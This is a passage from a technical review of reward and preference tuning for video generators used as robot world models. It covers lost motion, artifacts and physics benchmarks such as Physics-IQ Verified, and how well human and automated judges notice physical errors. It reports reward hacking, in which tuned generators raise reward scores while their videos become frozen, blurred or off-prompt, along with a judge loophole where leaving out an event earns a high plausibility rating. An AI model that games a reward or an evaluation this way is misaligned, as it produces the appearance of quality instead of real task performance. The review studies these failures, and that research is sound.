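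Studies need to isolate the effect of reward tuning because other decisions also affect motion. For instance, NVIDIA sped up training videos in which robots moved too slowly. In a clip played at double speed, a dropped object falls as if gravity were four times as strong.

NVIDIA's fine-tuning of the image-to-video version of the later Cosmos 3, on selected clips, gives no reward score to compare with a physics test.

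### What VideoAlign scores

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the reward model, VideoReward. They collected prompts from the internet, sorted them into eight categories, such as animals, food and vehicles, and expanded them with GPT-4o. After filtering and automated rewriting, 16,000 prompts remained, and 12 generators used them to produce 108,000 videos lasting three to six seconds. Professional annotators then compared 182,000 pairs of videos, judging separately which had better visual quality, which had better motion quality and which matched the text better, with ties allowed.

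Tied ratings turned out to be useful for training reward models. The plain Bradley–Terry rule doesn't allow ties, and a reward model fitted with it often gave clearly different scores to videos that annotators considered equal. Liu and colleagues switched to a version with a tie option. With their settings, two videos with equal scores have a two-thirds chance of tying, and each has a one-sixth chance of winning. This matters for tuning because an optimizer will exploit a difference in scores even when people see no difference between the videos.

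The reward model computes visual and motion quality from the video alone, before it processes the prompt. Liu and colleagues designed it this way so that a video's quality scores would not change with the prompt. As a result, the motion score for a world model's video can't depend on what should have happened. Only the text-alignment score depends on the prompt, and no score depends on a robot's commands. The eight prompt categories also don't include robots.

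Liu and colleagues warn that reward models fitted to older, poorer videos give noisy, biased scores that are easy to exploit. They also ran into reward hacking with their own reward model. Their derivation of DPO for flow models gave a penalty of $\beta(1-t)^2$ for moving away from the reference model, where $t$ is the share of noise. At 90% noise the penalty is only 1% of its full strength, so the generator could move far from the reference model in the earliest generation steps. This version produced visual artifacts, and a constant penalty did better on all three scores.

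### Less motion

Loss of motion is the best-documented side effect of preference tuning. In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a strong negative correlation between scores for motion and scores for visual quality. They say the scores come from their own reward model, which they trained on human labels for about 121,000 videos, so some of the correlation could come from the model rather than from the human labelers.

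Yang and colleagues compared several ways of tuning VideoCrafter2, an open text-to-video generator. VideoDPO, an earlier method that builds its preference pairs with an automated quality score, raised the total score on the VBench benchmark from 80.4 to 81.9 but lowered dynamic degree, the benchmark's measure of motion, from 42.5 to 32.6. Fine-tuning on the preferred videos alone reduced dynamic degree much less, to 40.1, but it also lowered the total score to 78.5.

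In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) followed the change over the course of training. They tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 against a reward model that scores half-denoised, compressed video instead of finished frames. This saves computation, but it also lets the reward act very directly on the generator's internal representation. The reward model had learned from human-style preference pairs and stayed fixed during the run. Training also included a loss on real video, as it did at NVIDIA.

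| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 | 0.74 |

Dynamic degree here is the percentage of test videos that count as moving. Of the 72 test videos, the number that counted as moving fell from 49 to 20, a drop far too large to attribute to chance. Spread measures how much generated videos differ from one another in the features that the reward model uses, relative to how much real videos differ. It shrank by about a third, so the outputs also became more alike.

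The first half of the run is more worrying for a developer. Ten of the 49 moving videos had stopped moving by step 500, but imaging quality had dropped by less than one point. Subject consistency, which measures how little the main object changes between frames, rose throughout, but this doesn't show that the videos improved, because a nearly frozen video also scores well on it.

In another run, Su and colleagues kept retraining the reward model but left out the safeguards that tie the generator to real video. Dynamic degree rose to 84 at step 350, then fell to 17 by step 450. Over those last hundred steps, the scores for aesthetics, consistency and smoothness all rose, and only imaging quality and dynamic degree indicated a problem.

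Some rewards inherently favour stillness. In one set of experiments on Cosmos models, Ye and colleagues used the average of five VBench scores as the reward. Three of those scores, for subject consistency, background consistency and smooth motion, are highest when nothing moves. Their own method raised the smaller model's subject consistency from 0.94 to 0.96 on videos made from text. They don't report dynamic degree, so it is impossible to tell whether objects became steadier or just moved less. The VideoAlign results for Cosmos-Predict2.5 have the same problem, since a higher score for motion quality doesn't mean more motion.

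Dynamic degree also counts camera movement, and losing that would do little harm to a world model for a robot arm with a fixed camera. Losing object motion could matter more. A generator biased towards stillness might show a mug being dropped less often or falling more slowly, but none of these studies counted such outcomes. The physics-based reward PhyMotion also reduced motion, so the problem isn't limited to rewards based on human preferences.

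### Visible artifacts

Tuning can also raise a generator's reward score while making its videos worse. Ye and colleagues tuned the smaller Cosmos model for 256 steps with VideoAlign as the reward model, using two published versions of GRPO (DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO). The rewards went up, but in blind comparisons voters preferred videos from the untuned model. DanceGRPO's videos had exaggerated colours and an artificial style, and often did not match part of the prompt. FlowGRPO's were blurry and jittery.

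When the prompt described mechanical arms handing a book to a seated person and then moving back, DanceGRPO's video scored 0.35 and the untuned model's scored −0.17, even though DanceGRPO's video didn't follow the prompt. For a kettle at a rolling boil, DanceGRPO's video scored 1.80 and the untuned model's scored 1.18, though Ye and colleagues describe DanceGRPO's video as static and over-stylized.

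FlowGRPO included a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which in theory should have prevented this. Ye and colleagues argue that the penalty is unreliable because it is computed on the tuned generator's own videos. Once those become strange, they no longer resemble the reference model's training data, and its estimates may mean little. In a test with a strong penalty, noisy textures spread across the videos even though the measured distance from the reference model stayed stable. The exponential tilt describes what an ideal optimizer would produce, and real tuning can do further damage that the formula doesn't predict.

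Su and colleagues found that reward tuning can damage videos quickly. When they trained without a loss on real video, the reward was close to its maximum after about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, had grid patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

Artifacts and lost motion can occur separately, so a check for one can easily miss the other. In a second run with a fixed reward, Su and colleagues' generator kept almost all of its motion at step 500, but imaging quality fell from 67.9 to 60.0. The run in the main table showed the opposite pattern at the same step.

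Artifacts are probably the less dangerous of the two in a world model, because developers can see them. They can still harm a policy that learns from oversaturated images and then has to act on real camera images.

### Did the physics get worse?

Testing whether reward tuning has made a generator's physics worse requires physics scores for the same generator under different rewards, which *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports. Lower dynamic degree and ugly textures aren't enough evidence on their own, because a clip can move less or look worse and still be physically possible.

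The researchers tuned the small Wan2.1 with several rewards on the same data and tested the results on VBench-2.0. Two of the rewards, VideoAlign and PickScore, came from human preferences. PickScore models people's choices between still images. The researchers' own reward uses a vision-language model without further training. They give the model yes-or-no questions about the video's match with the prompt, its physics and its visual quality. The reward rises with the probability the model assigns to reference answers and explanations prepared in advance. For physics and visual quality, the model also receives a real video with the same caption.

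| Reward | Physics | Materials | Other physics | Motion rationality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 37.4 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 51.1 | 66.7 | 46.0 | 36.8 | 29.5 |
| VideoAlign | 54.3 | 65.3 | 50.6 | 37.9 | 52.4 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 56.9 | 75.8 | 50.5 | 40.2 | 64.4 |

The scores in the physics column seem at first to count against the view that tuning for appeal distorts dynamics. Even PickScore, which learned from still images, raised the physics score, and VideoAlign raised it by almost six points.

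VBench-2.0's physics score is the average of four parts. If they count equally, the gain came entirely from materials. The "Other physics" column shows the average of the other three parts (mechanics, heat, and consistency between viewpoints), calculated from the published figures. That average fell under all three rewards, by about two points with VideoAlign and Diffusion-DRF and by more than six with PickScore.

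The materials score also rose by at least 29 points under every reward. That suggests a cause common to all the runs, perhaps training at a low resolution of 512 by 288 pixels, rather than something the generator learned from people's preferences. The setup also matters a lot. Su and colleagues list the same untuned generator at 60.0 on VBench-2.0 physics under different settings, higher than any tuned version in the table.

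Motion rationality, which concerns whether movements make sense, is closer to what a robot needs. It hardly changed with VideoAlign, fell slightly with PickScore and rose by about three points with Diffusion-DRF. So this comparison offers little evidence that human-preference rewards improved motion, and only weak evidence that they worsened it.

Diversity may be the most relevant column for a world model. It measures how much a generator's videos for the same prompt differ from one another. Tuning with PickScore halved diversity and tuning with VideoAlign reduced it by about a tenth, as one would expect if tuning concentrated probability on a few favoured futures. But videos can vary in style without varying in outcome, so the score doesn't show whether tuning eliminated outcomes such as a dropped mug. Diffusion-DRF increased diversity, which suggests that reward tuning doesn't have to narrow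 a generator's output.

Su and colleagues also report a physics score, but only for their safeguarded model, which scored 60.0 before tuning and 61.0 after. Scores on the same test for the versions that lost their motion would have been more informative.

In the Cosmos experiments, Ye and colleagues noticed that when a tuned model's denoising loss rises by more than 10%, its videos are mostly the result of reward hacking. A higher loss means the model has become worse at its original task of predicting recorded video. But exaggerated colours could cause much of the increase, so the rise doesn't establish that objects move incorrectly.

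The evidence is therefore strong that tuning reduces motion and introduces artifacts, at least in text-to-video models tuned heavily or without good safeguards. Evidence that it makes the dynamics wrong is limited and mixed. None of these studies measured whether tuning changed how often an action leads to each of its possible results, which is the distortion the theory predicts most clearly.

### How well the safeguards work

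Training on real video alongside the reward is the most promising protection against artifacts. Ye and colleagues' method, DDRL, replaces the usual penalty with the denoising loss on a fixed set of videos. Those videos don't change as the generator drifts, so the loss can't become meaningless as the reference model's estimates can. After 256 steps of tuning with DDRL, the reward had risen and voters preferred the result to the untuned model. The voters were fifteen researchers, about half of whom had co-written the paper. They chose the videos they liked better and weren't asked specifically about physics.

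Ye and colleagues prove that their full objective has its optimum at

$$p^*(x)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

This is the same exponential tilt, applied to recorded video instead of the reference model. The training code simplifies the objective, so the multiplier differs in practice, but clips with higher scores still gain probability. In the earlier example with two grips, tuning at $\beta=1$ would still inflate the fast grip's success rate from 60% to 80%. Anchoring to data keeps the generator close to real footage, but tuning still favors some real outcomes over others.

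Su and colleagues also included a loss on real video in their experiment, but dynamic degree still fell from 68 to 28. Suppose 68% of real clips contain movement but only 28% of a generator's clips do. If the generator is otherwise perfect, this mistake adds only 0.34 nats per clip to the loss, so a modest reward for stillness could outweigh it. DDRL may do better because of its different reward, its shorter training or the weight it gives to the data, but nobody can tell without a measurement of motion.

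The remedy in *CORE* also changes the reward. Su and colleagues retrain the reward model ten times for every generator update, using the generator's latest videos, so that it can learn to give lower scores to videos that exploit the reward in new ways. They also stop rewarding a generated video once it scores as high as the real video for the same prompt. This second change seems especially suitable for a world model because it removes the incentive to make videos more appealing than reality. It kept dynamic degree at 69, close to the starting value.

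Adding a further term, which pulls the features of each generated video towards those of the matching real one, raised dynamic degree above 80. More motion helps a text-to-video model that leaves a galloping horse standing still, but it improves a world model only if the motion would really have occurred. Subject consistency also fell, from 96.4 to 92.9, mostly because moving subjects changed more between frames.

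Early stopping helps if developers watch the right measure. After finding severe hacking at 256 steps, Ye and colleagues cut training to 128 steps for their main comparison and lowered the learning rate for the larger Cosmos model. The worst artifacts became milder. DanceGRPO still had the highest VideoAlign reward on the smaller model's text-to-video test, 0.715 compared with 0.604 for DDRL, but voters preferred DDRL by 10.5 percentage points. FlowGRPO's penalty, chosen to avoid the worst damage, prevented some of the hacking but also most of the learning, and the model ended with the same reward as the untuned one, 0.408.

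*Diffusion-DRF* shows how much a result can depend on when training stops. The researchers tested checkpoints throughout training and reported the best one for each method. VideoAlign's VBench-2.0 score peaked at step 500 and then declined. Their own method peaked at step 1,500 and collapsed after about 3,000. The figures in the physics table therefore come from checkpoints chosen using the benchmark itself. A developer who stopped when the reward levelled off might get a much worse model.

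Combining several rewards makes some kinds of cheating harder. In *Diffusion-DRF*, tuning with any single group of questions lowered the overall VBench-2.0 score below the untuned model's 53.0, and physics questions alone gave the lowest score, 51.8. Every pair of groups raised the score, to between 53.2 and 53.9, and all three together raised it to 55.4. Without real videos, or with videos that didn't match the captions, the gain was no larger than the normal variation between runs. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn physics best from comparisons in which one side is a real video.

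A simple average of rewards can also rise when one of its component scores falls, if the others improve enough. Under DanceGRPO, the smaller Cosmos model's text alignment fell from 1.69 to 1.50 on videos made from text, while its motion and visual quality scores rose enough to lift the average from 0.408 to 0.715. DDRL improved all three scores. Developers can catch such declines by checking each score separately, but the training algorithm optimizes only the average unless they add a limit.

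Yang and colleagues tried to correct the bias against motion. Their version of DPO gives a preferred video less weight if it moves less than the rejected one. If the two move equally, both have a weight of 1. If the preferred video's total motion score is two points lower, its weight falls to 0.62. VideoCrafter2's dynamic degree was 43.3 after this tuning, compared with 42.5 originally and 32.6 with VideoDPO. The reason for the recovery is not entirely clear, because the published formula also raises the rejected video's weight to 1.38 in that example, which should push the generator away from the livelier video. Yang and colleagues also used new preference labels, which may explain part of the recovery.

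Combining rewards cannot protect a property that none of them measures. A motion score can stop a generator from producing frozen scenes, and a physics score can discourage mugs that hang in the air. But if every score rates a clean hold at least as highly as a slip, and one rates it higher, the combined reward will still favour the hold.

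## What physics benchmarks measure and how models score

Developers can use physics benchmarks to find out whether tuning has damaged a generator's physics. These benchmarks compare the generator's videos with real footage of the same event, a physical law, or a judge's opinion of what could happen. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

Comparing a generated clip with a recording comes closest to testing physical fidelity. Judges and tests of physical laws both check plausibility, though the tests do so by measurement. Suppose a generator shows a gripper lifting a mug that in reality slipped and fell. A recording of the real attempt would expose the error, but a judge who sees only the clip would probably accept it. A test of physical laws would also miss the error because a steady lift breaks no law, although it could catch a mug that falls at constant speed. When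 the law and the starting state allow only one outcome, as with a ball dropped from rest, such a test comes close to checking fidelity too.

Some earlier tests of physical laws used simulated scenes. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, used them to study whether scaling up helps video models learn classical mechanics. Simulated scenes are easy to score because the simulator supplies the exact continuation of each one. But they differ from the natural video that most generators learn from, so a low score may partly reflect unfamiliar images. For this reason, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed real experiments for their benchmark, Physics-IQ.

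### How Physics-IQ works

Physics-IQ has 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Motamed and colleagues staged each scene twice and filmed it with three fixed cameras, which produced 396 eight-second clips. A model receives up to the first three seconds of a clip or, if it accepts only an image, the last frame of that opening. In the domino scene, this frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. Most models also receive a text description that doesn't reveal the outcome. The model then generates the next five seconds.

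A program marks the pixels that change from frame to frame in the generated and the real video, and four measures compare the two:

- Spatial overlap compares where anything moved at any time.
- Spatiotemporal overlap compares where things moved at each moment, so it also penalizes wrong timing.
- Weighted spatial overlap compares how much movement each place saw. It separates a pendulum, which keeps crossing the same spot, from a ball that rolls past once.
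- Mean squared error (MSE) compares the pixels themselves.

Each overlap is the area that moves in both videos divided by the area that moves in either. If the mug falls to the left in the recording and to the right in the generated clip, the overlap is small.

Even two real takes of one experiment don't match perfectly. Their average overlaps are 0.678, 0.535 and 0.577, so Motamed and colleagues treat these figures as the most a model can be expected to reach. With $\bar v$ for a model's average on a measure and $\bar r$ for the average between real takes, the score is

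$$S=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m}\frac{\bar v_m}{\bar r_m}-\left(\bar v_{\mathrm{MSE}}-\bar r_{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

where $m$ runs over the three overlaps. For example, the generator Runway Gen 3 had overlaps of 0.201, 0.115 and 0.116, which are 30%, 21% and 20% of the overlaps between real takes. Their average is about 24%, and its pixel error costs another 1.3 points. That gives about 22.5 out of 100, close to the published 22.8.

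These measures penalize frozen clips and moving cameras, both of which tuning for appeal might encourage. A frozen clip has no movement to overlap with the recording, so it scores zero on three of the four measures. A moving camera changes pixels everywhere, which lowers the overlap even if every object behaves correctly.

### Realism and physics in 2025

In the 2025 comparison, the version of Google's VideoPoet that starts from several frames scored highest, at 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos were often the most attractive.

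To measure visual realism, Motamed and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of videos of the same scene, one real and one generated, and asked it to identify the generated one. Accuracy no better than the 50% expected from guessing would mean that Gemini could not tell the generated videos from real ones. It identified Sora's videos 55.6% of the time and the other models' videos 74.8% to 86.9% of the time. The correlation between realism and the Physics-IQ score was −0.46, but it was not statistically significant ($p=0.249$).

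This result can't establish that realism and physics are unrelated, though it is often read that way. The comparison covered eight versions of six systems, and with eight points a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant. Removing Sora also changes the correlation in the published figures from negative to about +0.2. The result does show that realistic-looking video can't be assumed to have good physics, since the model with the most convincing videos had the lowest physics score.

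Sora also scored low partly because it often cut to another shot despite instructions to keep the camera still. Motamed and colleagues suggest that its training may have favoured artistic videos. If so, training for appeal made Sora worse at predicting what a fixed camera would record, but not necessarily at predicting how objects move.

In the peer-reviewed version of *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two clips was more physically plausible, using 25 scenes and blurring the clips slightly to hide differences in resolution. People chose a generated clip over the real one in only 3 of 200 trials. When both clips were generated, they favoured the model with the higher Physics-IQ score in three of four pairings, including VideoPoet over Sora by 19 to 6. So the score tracks people's judgments of physical plausibility,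 at least when the gap between models is large.

### What Physics-IQ Verified corrected

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) is an audit by a team that included two of the original authors. It found unclear text in 69 of the 198 test cases. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't give its speed, so a model could reasonably show it stopping short. The new prompt specifies that the ball hits the duck. This is fairer to a text-guided generator, but the model no longer has to predict whether the ball reaches the duck.

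The audit also found that 59 of the recordings contained movement unrelated to the experiment, such as a turning platform, which the overlap measures had counted. Rädsch and colleagues marked those areas by hand and removed them. Finally, they changed the scoring so that each test case $n$ has its own ceiling:

$$s_n=\frac{1}{4}\left[c\!\left(\frac{r_n^{\mathrm{MSE}}}{v_n^{\mathrm{MSE}}}\right)+\sum_m c\!\left(\frac{v_n^m}{r_n^m}\right)\right]$$

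The function $c$ caps each ratio at 1, so an unusually good result on one measure can't make up for a poor result on another. Pixel error now accounts for a quarter of the score, whereas under the old formula it lowered even Sora's score by only about three points.

The table shows six models that start from an image, under the original evaluation and with all three corrections.

| Model | Original | Verified |
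|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Wan2.2 fell from first place to third, partly because its score had benefited most from the irrelevant movement. Sora 2 gained the most. Better prompts alone roughly doubled its original score, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. The original score therefore depended on how the testers phrased the request as well as on the model's physical understanding.

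Sora 2 also changed over time. Its score fell from 42.8 in a single October 2025 run with the original prompts and scoring to 13.5 in December, and it stayed low in April 2026. Pixel error rose about eightfold between October and December, which would fit a camera that had started to move. Comparing a commercial generator before and after some change therefore requires knowing that nothing else changed in between.

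### Scores on Physics-IQ Verified in late 2026

As of 23 September 2026, the highest published score for a model starting from an image was 42.7, by NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super. For models that receive several frames of video, it was 48.4, by MAGI-1. MAGI-1 scored 30.2 when it started from an image, probably because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. A robot's world model that receives only the latest image has the same limitation.

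*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026) raised both figures, to 45.8 and 52.1, with the smaller Cosmos 3 Nano. Its method adds slots to the generator that carry a forecast of the scene alongside the video. The forecast comes from V-JEPA, the Meta model family that WMReward also uses, and training pushes the slots towards the features of what actually happened next. The system starts ten candidate videos and picks the one whose slots have moved furthest from the initial forecast. WMReward does nearly the opposite, picking the clip that V-JEPA 2 predicts best. Both methods can raise the score, so there is evidently no settled view on whether a good prediction should be unsurprising.

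Without the selection step, the scores were 43.6 and 49.5. The same paper also gives scores of 51.2 and 55.1, but these aren't comparable because they come from an experiment that trained the model on the centre camera's view of the test scenes and tested it on the side views.

Prompts still affect scores a great deal. Starting from an image, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 30.2 with ordinary prompts and 37.3 when a language model had rewritten them in NVIDIA's preferred format, with matching generation settings. That 7.1-point gain is larger than the 6.3 points that the slots added under the same settings.

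The best models get about halfway to the level of agreement between two real takes of the same scene. This is clear progress over the 2025 scores, although the scoring has changed, so the results can't be compared directly.

### Measuring whether a video obeys a law

Comparing a generated clip with a recording can show that the clip is wrong, but not which physical law it breaks. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether videos obey specific laws, without a reference video. It has 40 tasks, each with a generated starting image and a prompt. Eight models produced four videos per task, and software then tracked the objects and checked whether they followed a relationship that the law predicts.

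The checks use relationships that don't require knowing the scale of the scene. A ball thrown at 45° with speed $v$ that lands at its starting height travels a distance $R=v^2/g$ and rises to $H=v^2/4g$, where $g$ is gravity. The ratio $H/R$ is therefore one quarter whatever the speed or gravity. Most of the checks convert an error $e$ into a score of $1/(1+|e|/a)$, where $a$ sets how strict the check is, so an error as large as $a$ scores 0.5.

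Leaving out the scale also has a drawback for robotics, because a robot that has to catch a falling mug needs to know its actual speed. In a clip that runs at half speed, a ball's height still changes with the square of time, so the main free-fall check can't detect the wrong speed. NVIDIA sped up some slow robot clips before training, and this kind of ratio wouldn't reveal the effect on gravity.

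A vision-language model first checks whether each video is continuous and shows the required event. This check contributes 15% of the total score, and the physics measurement contributes the other 85% only if the video passes. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the highest average, 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.9 and Cosmos 3 Super with 42.5.

Every free-fall video passed the continuity check, but the average total for the task was 26.6. Since a passing video earns 12 to 15 points for continuity, the physics measurement must have averaged roughly 14 to 17 out of 100. The balls fell smoothly but did not accelerate as falling balls do. All eight models scored above 93 on liquid settling to the same level in connected vessels, a task that a model can get right by showing a familiar final state.

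Gao and colleagues checked the measuring software by running it on 480 simple animations built to obey the laws. The animations received an average physics score of 97.5. Generated videos are messier, and poor tracking could lower a model's score, but tracking errors alone are unlikely to explain free-fall scores this low.

### Scores that depend on a judge

Judges can cover far more situations because they need neither a recording nor an equation. PhyGenBench has 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws, according to *PhyEvolve* (2026). VideoPhy-2 focuses on actions and rates each video from 1 to 5 on how well it matches the prompt and on physical common sense. A video passes if both ratings are at least 4. WorldModelBench has 350 prompts and gives up to 3 points for following instructions, 5 for physics and 2 for common sense.

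In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the same five generators on two of these benchmarks and on Physics-IQ Verified, as part of their work on the reward SPAR. They used the hardest 180 prompts of VideoPhy-2, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as the judge.

| Model | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | VideoPhy-2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 40.6 | 62.1 | 59.8% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 34.8 | 65.8 | 53.3% |
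| Cosmos 3 Nano | 33.1 | 56.5 | 16.1% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 30.8 | 63.8 | 27.2% |
| CogVideoX1.5 5B | 18.0 | 60.8 | 22.8% |

Cosmos 3 Nano, which NVIDIA built for robots and other machines, ranks third on Physics-IQ's comparison with recordings but last on both benchmarks that use a judge. Part of the reason may be that Physics-IQ supplied a starting image, while the other two supplied only text. A team choosing a world model by its VideoPhy-2 score would prefer CogVideoX to Cosmos 3 Nano, even though CogVideoX's continuations matched real events much less well.

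The VideoPhy-2 pass rate also measures physics less directly than its name suggests, because a video must match its prompt to pass. Of Wan2.2's videos, 73% passed on physics but only 36% matched the prompt well enough, so most failures came from poor prompt-following. PhyGDPO's gains of a few points on VideoPhy-2 could also come partly from better prompt-following.

*PhyRubric* (2026) found that when a judge rates physics separately, a video can get a high rating by leaving out the event it was supposed to show. If a mug never falls, for example, the judge has no fall to mark as wrong. Open models left out the event in 20% to 44.5% of cases, compared with 8.6% for Google's Veo 3.1 and 5.7% for Seedance 2.5. Preference tuning often reduces motion, which could raise a generator's plausibility rating without improving its physics, but would lower its Physics-IQ score.

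Seedance 2.5 scored 44.2% on *PhyRubric*'s own benchmark, which was designed with this loophole in mind. Veo 3.1 scored 36.2%, and the best open model, HunyuanVideo-1.5, scored 14.9%.

Models score much higher on WorldModelBench. In *World Models Need a Physical Registry*, Cosmos 3 Nano earned 4.50 of the 5 points for physics before the slots were added and 4.82 afterwards. Even Mochi 1, a generator from 2024, scored 4.39. Because scores cluster so close to the maximum, the benchmark is poorly suited to detecting improvements or moderate damage from tuning. The modified Cosmos model earned 96% of the physics points here but less than half of the possible score on Physics-IQ Verified. Much of that gap probably arises because WorldModelBench judges whether a generated future is physically plausible, while Physics-IQ Verified compares it with what actually happened.

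### Realism and physics under one judge

*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate both realism and physics on 50 prompts. Half the prompts covered basic interactions between solids and fluids, and half covered sports such as diving and ballet.

| Model | Visual realism | Physics accuracy | Passed all four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 92% | 86% | 70% |
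| Veo 3 | 88% | 71% | 51% |
| Wan2.2 | 84% | 51% | 24% |

The other two criteria are the quality of motion and the match with the prompt. All three models did better on realism than on physics, and the gap was widest for Wan2.2. On the sports prompts, 96% of its videos were realistic, the highest share of the three, but only 43% were physically accurate.

These figures confirm that realistic videos often contain bad physics. The averages rank the three models in the same order on realism and physics, so they don't suggest that realism comes at the expense of physics. A better generator may be better at most things, but three models are too few to tell. Gemini's judgments of physics also matched human ones only 65% of the time in the sample that Cai, Qiu and colleagues checked.

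*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a more detailed breakdown, using separate questions about objects, actions and physics. Sora 2 scored 0.95 on objects, 0.75 on actions and 0.69 on physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. Both models nearly always generated the right objects but more often got their actions and physics wrong.

Sora 2 scores highest on physics in *MMGR* but fifth of six in the Physics-IQ Verified comparison. The tests differ in their prompts, in whether the model starts from an image and perhaps in the version of Sora 2, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a moving camera lowers a score only slightly when a judge rates plausibility, and much more when the video is compared with a recording from a fixed camera.

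### What the scores leave out

The benchmark clips are short. Physics-IQ tests five seconds of video, and most of the videos in Gao and colleagues' study have about 80 to 130 frames. A robot clearing a table needs predictions that stay accurate for longer. The benchmarks also cover few scenes, with 66 in Physics-IQ and 40 in the test of laws. A model could improve on dominoes and pendulums without predicting any better whether a gripper will hold a mug.

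A more basic problem is that Physics-IQ scores each clip against one recorded outcome. Suppose a similar benchmark filmed the fast grip once and gave a clip one point only if it ended the same way as the recording. The grip holds 60% of the time, so a world model with exactly the right frequencies would match the recording $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$ of the time on average. The model tuned at $\beta=0.5$, which shows a hold in 92% of its clips, would match it 58% of the time, and a model that never showed a drop would match it 60% of the time. The benchmark would therefore give higher scores to models with the distortion that made the robot choose the wrong grip.

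Physics-IQ mostly avoids this problem by using scenes with a predictable result. Rädsch and colleagues want prompts from which a person could predict the outcome with high confidence. That makes the scoring fair, but a high score is almost no evidence that a model gives uncertain outcomes the right probabilities. The second take of each scene helps set a ceiling for scores, but two takes are too few to estimate a frequency. To test frequencies, researchers could film the same grip fifty times, generate fifty clips from the same starting view and command, and compare the number of drops. If the grip held 60% of the time in reality but 92% of the time in the model's clips, the recordings would show about 20 drops and the clips about 4.

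None of these benchmarks gives the model a robot's commands, so none tests action faithfulness. Benchmarks for robot world models, such as WorldArena, come closer to testing a model the way it would be used.

Nearly all the comparisons are between different models, which also differ in size, data and architecture, so even a strong correlation between realism and physics across models wouldn't show what tuning does to any one of them. Most before-and-after results on Physics-IQ are for methods designed to improve physics, such as RDPO, and these results can be hard to interpret. RDPO's total gain was 1.3 points, while repeated runs of a single model in Rädsch and colleagues' tests typically varied by one or two points.

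*World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports that Cosmos-Predict2.5 scores 30.7 on Physics-IQ Verified when given an image and 37.4 when given video, but it doesn't compare the model's scores before and after tuning with VideoAlign. For that comparison, NVIDIA would have to test the merged model from just before reinforcement learning, or release it so that others can.

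## Whether people and automated judges notice physical errors

Preference tuning can correct only the physical errors that judges notice. If judges reliably spot impossible motion, tuning can teach a generator to avoid it. If they miss it, the error doesn't affect a clip's score, and tuning rewards only how the clip looks. That would support the view that tuning for appeal distorts dynamics.

The generator showed a mug passing through the gripper in 20% of its clips. Tuning at $\beta=0.5$ cut that share to 3%, but only because raters marked down every such clip. If they had noticed half of these clips, the share would have fallen only to 12%.

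### What untrained viewers see

In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary viewers notice such faults. They started from real clips, each showing a single physical event, some filmed from outside the scene and some from the viewpoint of a person working in a kitchen. Five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast, made versions of these clips from the first frame and a caption. Sixteen untrained viewers watched an even mix of real and generated clips, without being told which were which, and said whether each looked physically realistic. Every generated clip they saw contained a clear fault that the researchers had already found.

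The result is a number called Youden's J:

$$J=\pi_R-\pi_G$$

$\pi_R$ is the share of real clips that viewers call realistic, and $\pi_G$ is the share of generated clips that they call realistic. A perfect judge would have a score $J$ of 100%, and one who couldn't tell the difference would score 0%. When half the clips are real, the share of correct verdicts is $(1+J)/2$.

| Judge | J, third-person | Correct verdicts | J, first-person | Correct verdicts |
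|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers | 24.9–37.1% | 62–69% | 48.4–61.8% | 74–81% |
| Best of ten vision-language models | 19.1% | 60% | 9.8% | 55% |

Zhang, Jing and colleagues conclude that untrained people detect the faults reliably, which seems too strong for the third-person clips. Viewers' accuracy on those clips ranged from 62% to 69% across the five generators, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the clips were chosen because their faults were clear. Viewers were told to call a clip realistic unless they saw an obvious fault, so some of the misses may reflect caution.

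Viewers were much better at spotting physical errors in first-person clips, perhaps because generators were trained on less first-person video and make worse mistakes when the camera moves. This is encouraging for robotics, where cameras are often mounted on the robot's head or wrist, but the automated judges did worse on first-person clips.

The ten models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, called nearly every generated clip realistic. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed about 74% of the faulty third-person clips and 90% of the first-person ones. Giving it more frames didn't help. On third-person clips from Kling 2.5, its J fell from 13.7% at one frame per second to 8.1% at ten, while people scored 24.9%. Extra reasoning changed the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by two points at most. A judge that accepts almost everything provides very little signal for correcting a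 generator's physics.

### What experts found

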